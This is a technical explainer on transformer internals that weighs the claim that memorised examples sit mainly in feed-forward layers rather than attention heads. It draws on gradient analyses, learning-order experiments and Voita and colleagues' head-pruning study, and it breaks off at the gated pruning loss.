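# Whether self-attention memorises less than feed-forward layers, and what removing attention heads shows

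## How attention heads and feed-forward layers work, and what counts as memorising

The transformer is the neural network design behind most large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. It alternates self-attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, with feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. A common argument is that a transformer stores memorised training examples in its feed-forward layers, because useful attention patterns are hard to learn while fully connected layers store examples easily. Supporters often cite two 2019 studies, by Voita and colleagues and by Michel and colleagues, which removed many attention heads with little loss in performance. Judging the argument requires knowing what each layer computes and what counts as memorising.

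### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The English-German model of Vaswani and colleagues had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The model looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned in training, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The length of these vectors is the model's width, written d, which is 512 in the base version of the translation model.

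From then on each token has a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. An attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it make up a block. Language models have 12 to 96 or more blocks, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). A step called layer norm also rescales the vectors to keep their values in a workable range, but the formulas below leave it out.

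After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

### One attention head, and several

Jurafsky and Martin motivate attention with two sentences, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide." "It" means the chicken in the first and the road in the second, and a fixed vector for "it" cannot capture the difference. An attention head adds the missing context by taking a weighted average of information from other tokens. A model that processes text from left to right has not yet reached "tired" or "wide" when it processes "it", so the vector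 for "it" at that point may well draw on both nouns.

Write $x_i$ for the vector of token i. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W^K, \qquad v_i = x_i W^V$$

It then scores every available token j against token i, turns the scores into weights, averages the values, and multiplies by an output matrix that brings the result back to width d:

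$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W^O$$

Suppose "it" scores 2 against "chicken", 1 against "road" and 0 against "because", and ignore the other words. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of what the head passes on comes from "chicken". These weights are called the head's attention pattern.

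The attention scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of components in each query and key vector, to help training. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more components tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, become extremely small.

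The query and key matrices affect a head's output only through the attention pattern. The value and output matrices determine only what the head copies and writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. This matters for any claim that attention is hard to learn, because a head with a uniform pattern still passes on an average of the tokens through trainable value and output weights.

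An attention layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the base translation model, each with queries, keys and values of length 64. The usual description has the layer join the eight averaged vectors end to end and multiply the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as a sum. Cut the large matrix into one slice per head, and with $r^h$ for the averaged vector of head h,

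$$[r^1, r^2, \ldots, r^8]\, W^O = \sum_{h=1}^{8} r^h\, W^O_h$$

Removing a head therefore drops one term from a sum. The other heads in that layer compute the same outputs as before, but every later layer receives a different input.

### Three kinds of attention in a translation model

The original transformer has an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation one token at a time. Attention does a different job in each of three places:

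- In encoder self-attention, every source token can draw on every other source token.
- In decoder self-attention, each token of the translation can draw on itself and on earlier tokens of the translation. The model blocks the later ones, since they would give away the answer during training.
- In encoder-decoder attention, the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder's output. This is the only route by which the source sentence reaches the translation.

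The base Transformer has six encoder blocks and six decoder blocks, with eight heads in each attention layer. It therefore has 48 heads each for encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and encoder-decoder attention, or 144 in all. Language models such as GPT-3 have no encoder and use only decoder self-attention, so findings about encoder-decoder heads don't directly apply to them.

### The feed-forward layer as a set of keys and values

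The feed-forward layer takes the vector of a single token, expands it to a larger inner width (2,048 in the base model, four times d), sets negative numbers to zero, and projects back down:

$$\text{FF}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The same formula reads more tellingly as a sum over the 2,048 hidden units:

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{2048} \max(0,\; x \cdot k_i + b_{1,i})\; v_i \;+\; b_2$$

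Here $k_i$ is the i-th column of $W_1$ and $v_i$ is the i-th row of $W_2$. Each unit compares the input with its key $k_i$, and if the match is good enough, it adds its value $v_i$ to the stream in proportion to the match. The terms "key" and "value" are also used in attention, but an attention head computes its keys and values from each input text, whereas those of a feed-forward layer are weights and so are the same for every input.

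The researchers who introduced the transformer had already pointed out this resemblance, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) noted that replacing the cut-off at zero with a softmax and removing the biases turns a feed-forward layer into attention over a fixed list of learned keys and values. They then built a transformer without feed-forward layers, adding such a list to each attention head instead, and it performed about as well as ordinary transformers on standard language modelling tests. The parameter count stays the same if each list has as many entries as the feed-forward layer had hidden units.

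The idea that feed-forward layers are a model's memory comes mainly from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They took a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, sampled 10 keys from each layer, and found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students in language processing found at least one pattern in the passages for every key, and 65% to 80% of the passages fitted some pattern. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows.

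The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top word was the next word in the passage that most strongly activated the matching key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Units also acted together. A typical input activated hundreds of them per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual unit.

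This is "memory" only in a loose sense, because a key that responds to any passage ending in "substitutes" detects a pattern common to many texts rather than storing one particular text. Where a single unit did agree with the layer's prediction, the predicted word was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and Geva and colleagues suggest that individual units may hold very common patterns. They did not run a matching analysis of attention layers, so their study does not show which kind of layer memorises more. The key-value reading has held up as a description of what the units respond to. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the units with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to break a model's activity into parts, and finds little difference between the two.

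### Counting parameters

At width 512 with eight heads, the weights in one layer of each kind come to the following, leaving out a few thousand biases.

| Part | Matrices | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key weights | two of 512 × 512 | 524,288 |
| Value and output weights | two of 512 × 512 | 524,288 |
| Attention layer, total | four of 512 × 512 | 1,048,576 |
| Feed-forward layer | 512 × 2,048 and 2,048 × 512 | 2,097,152 |

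With the usual fourfold inner layer, a transformer block of any width $d$ has $4d^2$ weights in attention and $8d^2$ in the feed-forward layer. If every weight stored the same amount, feed-forward layers would hold two thirds of what a language model's blocks had memorised simply because they are bigger. A fair comparison has to give both sides the same number of weights or measure memorisation per weight. Only half of the attention weights are used to compute attention patterns.

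In a translation model, each decoder block has two attention layers (self-attention and encoder-decoder attention) and one feed-forward layer, so attention and feed-forward layers have the same number of weights in the decoder. Across the whole base model, attention has about 18.9 million weights and the feed-forward layers have about 25.2 million.

### Memorising and generalising

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) describe a simple case of generalisation, in which a model correctly adds two numbers without having seen that sum. They also imagine a training text that states the 31-digit value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that reproduces every digit might have stored the number, but it might equally have done the multiplication.

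Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) give the standard example of memorisation without any generalisation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". No rule connects these labels to the pictures. Inception, a mostly convolutional image network, still learned the assigned label for 100% of the training pictures, but it scored 9.78% on new ones, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels and the same settings, it scored about 86% on new pictures. A fully connected network with three hidden layers also reached 100% on the random labels.

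The same paper proves that a two-layer feed-forward network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. This result concerns memorisation capacity, which is how many arbitrary examples a network of a given size can store. It guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

Real data rarely separate so cleanly, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, complain that the field has no agreed definition and that many papers use "memorisation" for any learning at all. The most careful definition is Feldman's, from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). It compares training with and without the example in question. For an example i with input $x_i$ and correct output $y_i$, in a training set D,

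$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\,f(x_i) = y_i\,] - \Pr[\,f'(x_i) = y_i\,]$$

where f is a model trained on all of D and f′ a model trained on D without example i. If the model is right 95% of the time with the example and 10% without it, the score is 0.85 and the model has memorised. If it is right 95% of the time either way, the score is zero. The drawback is cost, since each example needs its own retrained models.

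Studies of large language models mostly test verbatim recall instead. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, describe the usual procedure, which is to give the model the opening of a training passage and check whether it continues word for word. This needs no retraining, but it can overstate memorisation. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of "The murder was committed by", which a model may complete with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder. They compared the probability of each continuation after its own opening with its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual test would label memorised were consistent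 with the continuation simply being common.

A third approach measures capacity by training models on random data, which they can only memorise. Morris and colleagues trained transformers on ever larger sets of random token strings until the amount stored stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. That figure is for whole models and is not broken down into attention and feed-forward weights.

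### Test scores, masking and pruning

The head-removal studies instead measure how well a model still does its task. For translation the usual score is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a machine translation matches reference translations. For scale, Vaswani and colleagues' base model scored 25.8 on English-German development data. A version trained with one wide head per layer instead of eight scored 24.9, and one with 16 narrower heads also scored 25.8. Cutting the length of queries and keys from 64 to 16 lowered the score by 0.7 points, which they took to suggest that working out which tokens match "is not easy".

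Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens. Perplexity per word can't be compared with perplexity per word piece. Perplexity can also disagree with BLEU. When Vaswani and colleagues turned off label smoothing, a training technique that discourages overconfident predictions, perplexity improved from 4.92 to 4.67 but BLEU worsened from 25.8 to 25.3.

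Masking a head means setting its output to zero in a trained model and leaving everything else unchanged. Pruning means permanently removing parts of a network, with or without further training. A head is redundant if removing it leaves a chosen test score unchanged, given the rest of the model. For example, if two heads carry the same information, either one is redundant as long as the other remains.

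## The argument that attention patterns are hard to learn and feed-forward memories are easy

Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. An attention head is useful only once its pattern picks out the right tokens.
2. Training finds such patterns slowly, because little of the error signal gets through the softmax to the query and key weights.
3. A feed-forward layer already works as a set of stored keys and values, so training can write a new association straight into it.
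4. Training strengthens whichever weights reduce the error soonest.
5. Memorised examples therefore end up in the feed-forward layers.

The steps of this argument come from different papers. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) supports the claim that attention is slow to learn, tracing long stalls in training to the softmax. The idea that feed-forward layers are ready-made memories comes from Geva and colleagues, and the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues show that a fully connected network can fit examples whose labels follow no rule. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) comes closest to the last two steps, with evidence that feed-forward layers learn simple associations before attention learns which tokens to attend to.

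The opening step is the weakest, since training can shape the value and output weights even of a head with a uniform pattern.

### Capacity, speed and location

The conclusion can mean three different things:

- Capacity: with the same number of weights, attention can store fewer arbitrary examples than a feed-forward layer.
- Speed: attention could store as many, but training takes longer to get them in.
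- Location: in the models people actually train, attention holds less of what the model has memorised.

A layer that learns slowly may still be able to memorise a lot. Feed-forward layers may hold most of the memorised material simply because they are larger.

The numbered steps concern how fast attention and feed-forward layers learn. They indicate where memories are stored only if we also assume that the error on a training example disappears before attention has learned much from it. This is plausible, because once a model gives the right token a probability near one, the error signal from that example is close to zero and no layer learns much more from it. The steps don't establish how much attention could memorise, because a weak gradient early in training does not limit what the weights could represent. Establishing that requires separate proofs and tests. The head-removal studies of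 2019 examined trained models, so they at most provide evidence about where memories are stored.

### The gradient on an attention score

For a token attending to others, let $s_i$ be its score on token i, $\alpha_i$ the resulting weight and $v_i$ the value of token i. The head averages the values into $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$. Let g be the gradient of the training error with respect to o, the direction in which moving o would raise the error fastest. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the gradient of the error with respect to the scores.

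Raising the weight $\alpha_j$ slightly moves o along $v_j$, so the error changes at the rate $g \cdot v_j$. The scores act on the weights through the softmax. Because the weights must sum to one, raising one score lifts its own weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i(1-\alpha_i), \qquad \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial s_i} = -\alpha_i\alpha_j \quad (j \neq i)$$

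Putting the two together gives the gradient on a score:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i\, g\cdot v_i - \alpha_i \sum_j \alpha_j\, g\cdot v_j = \alpha_i\; g\cdot(v_i - o)$$

Training moves each score against its gradient, so a score rises when its token's value would reduce the error more than the current average does. The formula also shows that learning can stall. If the head spreads its attention over many tokens, every $\alpha_i$ is small, and so are the score gradients. If one token takes all the weight, o equals that token's value and the other weights are zero, so every score gradient vanishes, even if it is the wrong token. According to *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025), these flat regions of the softmax can hinder training. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, an idealised form of gradient descent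 is enough to push attention towards a single token.

For comparison, a feed-forward layer adds up value vectors, each multiplied by its unit's activation $h_i$. With g now standing for the gradient on that layer's output, the gradient on a value vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = h_i\, g$$

Feed-forward units don't compete with each other, and their gradients have no average to subtract. A unit with zero activation learns nothing from the example, but many other units are usually active.

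Suppose a head attends uniformly to 100 tokens, so each weight is 0.01, and g has length 1. One token has a useful value vector, which has length 1 and points directly against g, while the other 99 value vectors are perpendicular to g. Then $g \cdot v$ is −1 for the useful token and 0 for the rest, and $g \cdot o$ is −0.01. The score gradient is 0.01 × (−1 + 0.01) = −0.0099 on the useful token and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 on each of the others. A gradient step of size 1 raises the useful token's weight from 1% to about 1.01%.

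For a small step, the fall in error is the step size times the sum of the squared gradients, which allows a direct comparison:

| What the step changes | Size of the gradient | Fall in error per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 attention scores | 0.0099 on the useful token, 0.0001 on each other | about 0.0001 |
| The 100 value vectors in the head | 0.01 each | 0.01 |
| One feed-forward value vector with activation 1 | 1 | 1 |

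On these assumptions, the feed-forward layer learns 10,000 times faster than the attention pattern. This ratio is only a rough guide, because a real head adjusts matrices that all tokens share rather than individual scores and values, and tokens with similar vectors reinforce each other's gradients.

The disadvantage also shrinks as the head improves. When the useful token's weight reaches 0.5, its score gradient is 0.5 × (−1 + 0.5) = −0.25, about 25 times as large as at the start. Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop that adds to this effect. A helpful value attracts more attention, and the extra attention gives it a stronger gradient, which makes it more helpful still. One would therefore expect slow progress followed by a sudden jump.

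Hoffmann and colleagues saw such jumps in small image transformers. Each picture contained two digits and two items of clothing. If the digits matched, the model had to name the item at the top right. If not, it had to name the one at the bottom left. A model that ignored the digits could score 40% to 55%. The transformers stayed at that level for hundreds of passes through the data before improving abruptly, and some runs had not improved after 1,000 passes. A convolutional network of comparable size learned the task immediately.

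Before the jump, attention was distributed unevenly across tokens and fell mostly on the wrong ones, so the right ones had small weights and small gradients. Hoffmann and colleagues then divided the attention scores by their actual spread whenever that spread was small, which keeps differences between scores from fading in the softmax. This removed much of the problem, making training faster and allowing more runs to succeed. The improvement is good evidence that the softmax was slowing learning on that task.

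### Value weights, optimisers and stored vectors

One objection is that the difficulty concerns learning which tokens a head attends to, and is much less of an obstacle to learning what it outputs. In the table, the head's value vectors have gradients of 0.01, which are small but a hundred times more effective than the score gradients. The output weights also get a direct gradient, since they act after the averaging. In the extreme case where all tokens have the same value vector, $v_i - o$ is zero for every token and the scores get no gradient. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026), a study of very deep image-generating transformers, proves this and points out that the value and output weights can still learn.

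Diluting a gradient a hundredfold need not slow learning a hundredfold, because most transformers train with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. A weight whose gradients are consistently 0.0001 therefore moves about as far per step as one whose gradients are consistently 1.

Adam's rescaling cannot help, though, if the useful part of the gradient is small compared with its random variation between batches, because Adam enlarges both. Raising the learning rate did not help Hoffmann and colleagues either, because other parts of the gradient were already large.

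In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) removed both suspected causes of the plateau by using Adam and replacing softmax attention with a linear version that has no flat regions. Their one-layer, one-head model read 16 numbers and had to output the remainder when the sum of each neighbouring pair was divided by 17. Performance still stalled and then jumped. During the stall, the attention pattern was already moving slowly towards the right positions.

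They then multiplied the attention on the right positions by 10, which shortened the stall, and by 0.2 or 0.5, which lengthened it. Starting with trained query and key weights and embeddings, and holding them fixed, removed the stall, but starting with a trained feed-forward layer did not. Attention patterns were therefore the bottleneck on this task, for some reason other than the softmax. However, the task has a general rule and every batch was new, so the experiment measures how hard it is to learn where to look and involves no memorisation.

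A different objection is that a feed-forward layer is itself almost an attention layer, as Sukhbaatar and colleagues showed by rewriting one as the other. They built a transformer without feed-forward layers, in which each head's learned keys and values share a single softmax with the tokens of the text. A stored value vector in such a head gets the gradient $\alpha_i g$, scaled down by its attention weight like that of any other value vector. With 2,048 stored vectors, uniform attention would give each of them a weight below 0.0005. The model still matched the final performance of ordinary transformers. This makes it hard to argue that the softmax keeps attention from serving as a memory, although it doesn't show that the model learned as quickly. The remaining difference is that training can adjust a feed-forward layer's keys and values directly, but not those of an ordinary head.

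### Which associations models learn first

Chen and colleagues designed a task in which the two kinds of learning compete. Each training text is a string of characters in which a trigger character recurs. Half the time, the trigger is followed by a character chosen anew for each text, which a model can find only by looking back. The other half of the time, it is followed by a fixed "noise" character that is the same in every text, so a model only needs to associate it with the current token.

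The two-layer transformer learned to predict the noise character after a trigger within the first few training steps. It learned to attend to earlier characters later and more slowly. The second feed-forward layer stored the association between the trigger and the noise character. After a trigger, the full model gave the noise character a probability of about 0.5, as the training data warranted. With that layer removed, the model gave the correct character a probability of about 0.98.

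Chen and colleagues also prove a result about the first step of gradient descent, for a simplified model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer. All the trainable weights start at zero. Every value vector is then the same, so the query and key weights get no gradient, and the contest is between the feed-forward weights and the value weights. Let m be the number of training texts, T their length, N the number of ordinary tokens in the vocabulary, and p the frequency of noise after a trigger. After one step, each layer favours the noise token over every other token by a margin of roughly

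$$\text{feed-forward: } \eta_f\left[\,p \pm \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{m}}\,\right] \qquad\quad \text{attention: } \eta_v\left[\,\frac{p}{N} \pm \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{m}\big(\tfrac{1}{TN}+\tfrac{1}{N^2}\big)} + \tfrac{1}{m}\right)\right]$$

where the η are the two learning rates and the terms after ± bound the random error, leaving out constants and logarithms. The feed-forward signal stands out from the error after a number of texts that hardly depends on N. The attention signal is N times weaker and needs on the order of N texts, as well as a learning rate about N times larger. The cause is the same dilution as in the 100-token example, because the value weights learn from an average over the whole text.

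This result is the best support for the speed claim, but it concerns a pattern that recurs across many texts. Learning that the noise character follows the trigger is closer to learning that "the" often follows "of" than to memorising a particular example. The result also depends on the model having a feed-forward layer. When Chen and colleagues trained a model without one, the value weights stored the noise association instead.

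They found a similar order in Pythia-1B, a language model with public checkpoints from many stages of its training. They gave it sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". The model consistently predicted "the" between roughly 10 and 1,000 training steps, and began to predict the right name instead only after about 2,000. For "Madrid is located in", the trained model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. Replacing some feed-forward weights with an approximation that keeps only the strongest components of a matrix lowered the probability of "the" to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" to 0.300. The removed components had been promoting the generic word, and the model could still recall the fact about Madrid without them.

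In an earlier study, *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) found the same separation inside attention on a similar task without noise. They tracked the weights of a two-layer model as it learned to look back for a character. The output associations, which turn an attended token into a prediction, formed while attention was still close to uniform, before the focused patterns appeared. The model behaved much the same when they trained all its weights and gave it a standard feed-forward layer. A head can thus start to store associations well before it has a useful attention pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the argument's first step.

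Learning facts about individuals reverses the order. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained an eight-layer transformer on biographies of invented people, each with six random attributes, such as birthplace and employer. No rule predicts these attributes, so the model had to memorise them. The tests used wordings it had not seen for that person. The model first learned how common each attribute value was, then stalled for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and only then learned which values belonged to which person.

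Zucchet and colleagues attribute the stall to how the error signal travels through the model. In trained models of this kind, early attention gathers the parts of a name at its last token, feed-forward layers look up the person's details there, and later attention carries the right detail to where the model needs it. Until that later attention develops, an error in predicting a birthplace spreads over irrelevant tokens, and little of it reaches the name. To test this, they trained a new model from scratch using the attention patterns of an already trained one, and the stall disappeared. Patterns from early in the original training run worked worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the model was then attending to words such as "native of" and ignoring the name.

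In this experiment, attention learned which tokens to attend to before the feed-forward layers stored the facts. This is compatible with feed-forward layers learning first in other cases. A feed-forward layer can learn a prediction at once when everything it needs is already in the current token's vector, as with the noise character. If the prediction depends on information elsewhere in the text, attention must first learn to bring that information into the vector. Memorising a long passage word for word probably involves both attention and feed-forward layers, because the next word often depends on more than the current one.

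The stall also appeared at different learning rates and model sizes, and when Zucchet and colleagues replaced attention with recurrent layers, which carry information along a text step by step. It is therefore a general problem of moving information between tokens rather than one specific to attention. Their later experiments, however, favour the location claim. Training a finished model on new people quickly damaged its recall of facts about the old ones, while its attention patterns hardly changed. A small feed-forward network with no attention showed the same damage, so they concluded that changes in the feed-forward memories were mainly responsible.

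Other results complicate the speed claim. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) compares an attention-only model with a model that has the same number of weights but uses a single head and a feed-forward layer. The model with the feed-forward layer was harder to train, and it had not reached its full potential when the attention-only model had finished learning. Agarwal and colleagues note that attention patterns often settle early in training while the values keep changing, the opposite of what we would expect if attention patterns were hard to learn.

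*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) used simple classifiers to identify which sequence a one-layer transformer was processing from the output of either its attention or its feed-forward layer. With the feed-forward output, the classifiers never reached 50% accuracy, and they got worse as training went on. The paper suggests that this is because attention makes the sequences easy to tell apart, while the feed-forward layer turns each one into its next symbol. If so, memorisation of a sequence can't be clearly attributed to one layer.

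### How many examples a sparse pattern needs

Gradients affect how quickly training finds a pattern, but theory is more favourable to attention on how many examples it needs to learn one. In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) showed that the number of examples a head needs to learn a sparse function, whose output depends on only a few of the T tokens in a text, grows with the logarithm of T. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 doubles the logarithm, so the number of examples needed roughly doubles instead of rising a hundredfold.

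The proof counts how many meaningfully different functions a head can compute. Take m training texts, and let $\mathcal{N}$ be the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them on all m texts. For a head with limited weights, leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors,

$$\log \mathcal{N} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log(mT), \qquad C = (L B_X)^2\Big(B_V'^{\,2/3} + (B_{QK} B_V)^{2/3}\Big)^3$$

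$B_X$ limits the length of the token vectors, $B_V$ and $B_V'$ are two measures of the size of the value weights, $B_{QK}$ limits the combined query and key weights, and L is the steepness of the activation function after the head. The gap between error on the training texts and error on new ones is at most about $\sqrt{C\log(mT)/m}$. The text length T enters only through a logarithm because the attention weights always sum to one, so the largest change to any single score limits how much a small change to the scores can move the head's output, however many tokens there are.

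A small gap limits overfitting and rules out fitting random labels, but the guarantee weakens as C grows. Where the query-key term dominates, doubling both $B_{QK}$ and $B_V$ raises C sixteenfold, and without limits on the weights there is no guarantee. Sharp patterns also need large scores. To put 99% of its attention on one token out of 100, a head must score that token about 9.2 higher than each of the others.

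Edelman and colleagues prove that the limits on the weights matter. Without them, even heads working on vectors of three numbers have a pseudo-dimension of at least log T, rounded down, where T is the length of the text. The pseudo-dimension is a measure of memorisation capacity. It is the largest number of examples for which changing the weights can produce every possible combination of outputs above and below given thresholds. Here it grows with T although the number of weights stays the same. The bound for limited weights also loosens as heads are added, and its dependence on T could become linear if the model learns its position vectors instead of using fixed ones.

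The result does not show that attention overfits less than a feed-forward layer. Other researchers had already proved similar bounds, also based on the size of the weights, for other kinds of network, and a feed-forward layer processes one token at a time, so text length does not affect its computation. If anything, the bound weakens the claim that attention patterns are hard to learn. In experiments on functions of a few randomly chosen inputs, the number of examples that transformers needed grew roughly as predicted. A training set can therefore contain enough examples to identify the right pattern long before gradient descent finds it.

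## The Voita study of translation heads

Another approach is to examine how many heads in a trained model learned to attend to anything useful. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) did this for machine translation in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They ranked the encoder's 48 heads, worked out what the top-ranked ones attended to, and then removed most of the heads while the encoder continued training.

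Voita's team used the base Transformer of Vaswani and colleagues, with six encoder layers of eight heads each. They trained separate versions to translate from English into Russian, German and French, each on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. They trained another English-Russian model on 6 million pairs from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles.

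### Ranking the heads

The main ranking came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that researchers originally designed to trace an image classifier's output back to single pixels. It starts from the score of the token that the model ranks first and divides that score among the neurons that fed into it, according to how much each contributed. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons one step further back. When a neuron v adds up inputs u with weights $W_{uv}$, the relevance r passed back to each input is

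$$r_u = \sum_v \frac{W_{uv}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u'v}\,u'}\; r_v$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron whose relevance is 1, they receive relevance of 0.75 and 0.25, so the total stays the same at each step. Voita and colleagues stopped at the encoder layer they were studying and added up the relevance of each head's neurons. They divided each head's sum by the layer's total, then averaged this share over all the tokens the model generated on a development set. The ranking therefore compares heads within a layer, not across layers.

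They also measured each head's confidence, which is its largest attention weight averaged over many tokens, excluding attention to the end-of-sentence symbol. A head with a confidence of 0.8 puts, on average, 80% of its attention on a single token.

In each layer, a few heads were much more relevant than the rest, and these were mostly the confident ones. The clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence.

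Relevance describes how the existing model produces its output. It doesn't measure how well the model would perform without a given head, so Voita et al. then removed heads.

### Three roles and their tests

Looking through the attention patterns of the top-ranked heads, Voita and colleagues identified three roles:

- A positional head gives its largest weight to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice this was always the token just before or just after the current one.
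- A syntactic head gives its largest weight to a grammatically related word, such as a verb's object. It must do so at least 10% more accurately than a baseline that always picks the most common relative position for that relation.
- A rare-word head attends to the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

For the syntactic test, Voita and colleagues ran an automatic parser over many held-out sentences and checked four relations in both directions. In the WMT English-Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for the positional baseline. The best head for finding a verb's subject scored 45%, against a baseline of 35%. The subtitles model did much better on subjects, scoring 77% against a baseline of 45%. Voita and colleagues suggest this is because subtitles contain far more first- and second-person sentences, so a translator has to pay more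 attention to who the subject is.

The baseline matters because word order alone reveals a lot about grammar. The best head for going from a noun to its adjective reached 74%, but the baseline reached 72%.

The rare-word head was the first-layer head with low confidence but high relevance, and every model had one. Among sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most common, the subtitles model's rare-word head pointed to the rarest token in 66% and to one of the two rarest in 83%.

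All three roles are general rules about which tokens to attend to, and they apply to sentences the model has never seen. Some heads may still have helped to memorise training examples. The study didn't test for this, and it would have counted a head that responded to a few particular training sentences among the heads without a role.

### A gate on each head

To find out whether the heads without a role were redundant, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head h by a gate $g_h$. In the notation used earlier for a sum over heads, the layer's output becomes

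$$\sum_{h=1}^{8} g_h\, r^h\, W^O_h$$

A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. Each gate has the same value for every sentence.

The aim was to translate well with as few open gates as possible, so the natural penalty is the number of gates that are not zero. Gradient descent can't use this number. A gate counts as one whether its value is 0.9 or 0.1, so the slope is zero everywhere except where a gate reaches zero, and there the count jumps. Trying every combination of open and closed gates is also impractical, since 48 heads allow $2^{48}$ of them, or about 280 trillion.

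Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, had found a way round this, which is to make each gate random and penalise its probability of being open. Their gates follow what they call the Hard Concrete distribution. To sample one, draw a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and compute

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad \bar{s} = s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma, \qquad g = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$$

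Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The second step stretches that range slightly, so that it runs from γ (just below 0) to ζ (just above 1). The third step sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so many samples are exactly 0 or exactly 1. Training adjusts log α to make the gate more or less likely to be open, while β controls how strongly the samples cluster near 0 and 1. Because the randomness comes only from u, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in log α would have changed the sampled gate.

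The probability that a gate is open is now a smooth function:

$$P(g \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

Louizos and colleagues illustrate the gates with β = 0.5, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1. With these settings, a gate with log α = 0 is open 77% of the time, and one with log α = −3 is open 14% of the time.

Voita and colleagues added these probabilities to the usual translation loss:

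$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

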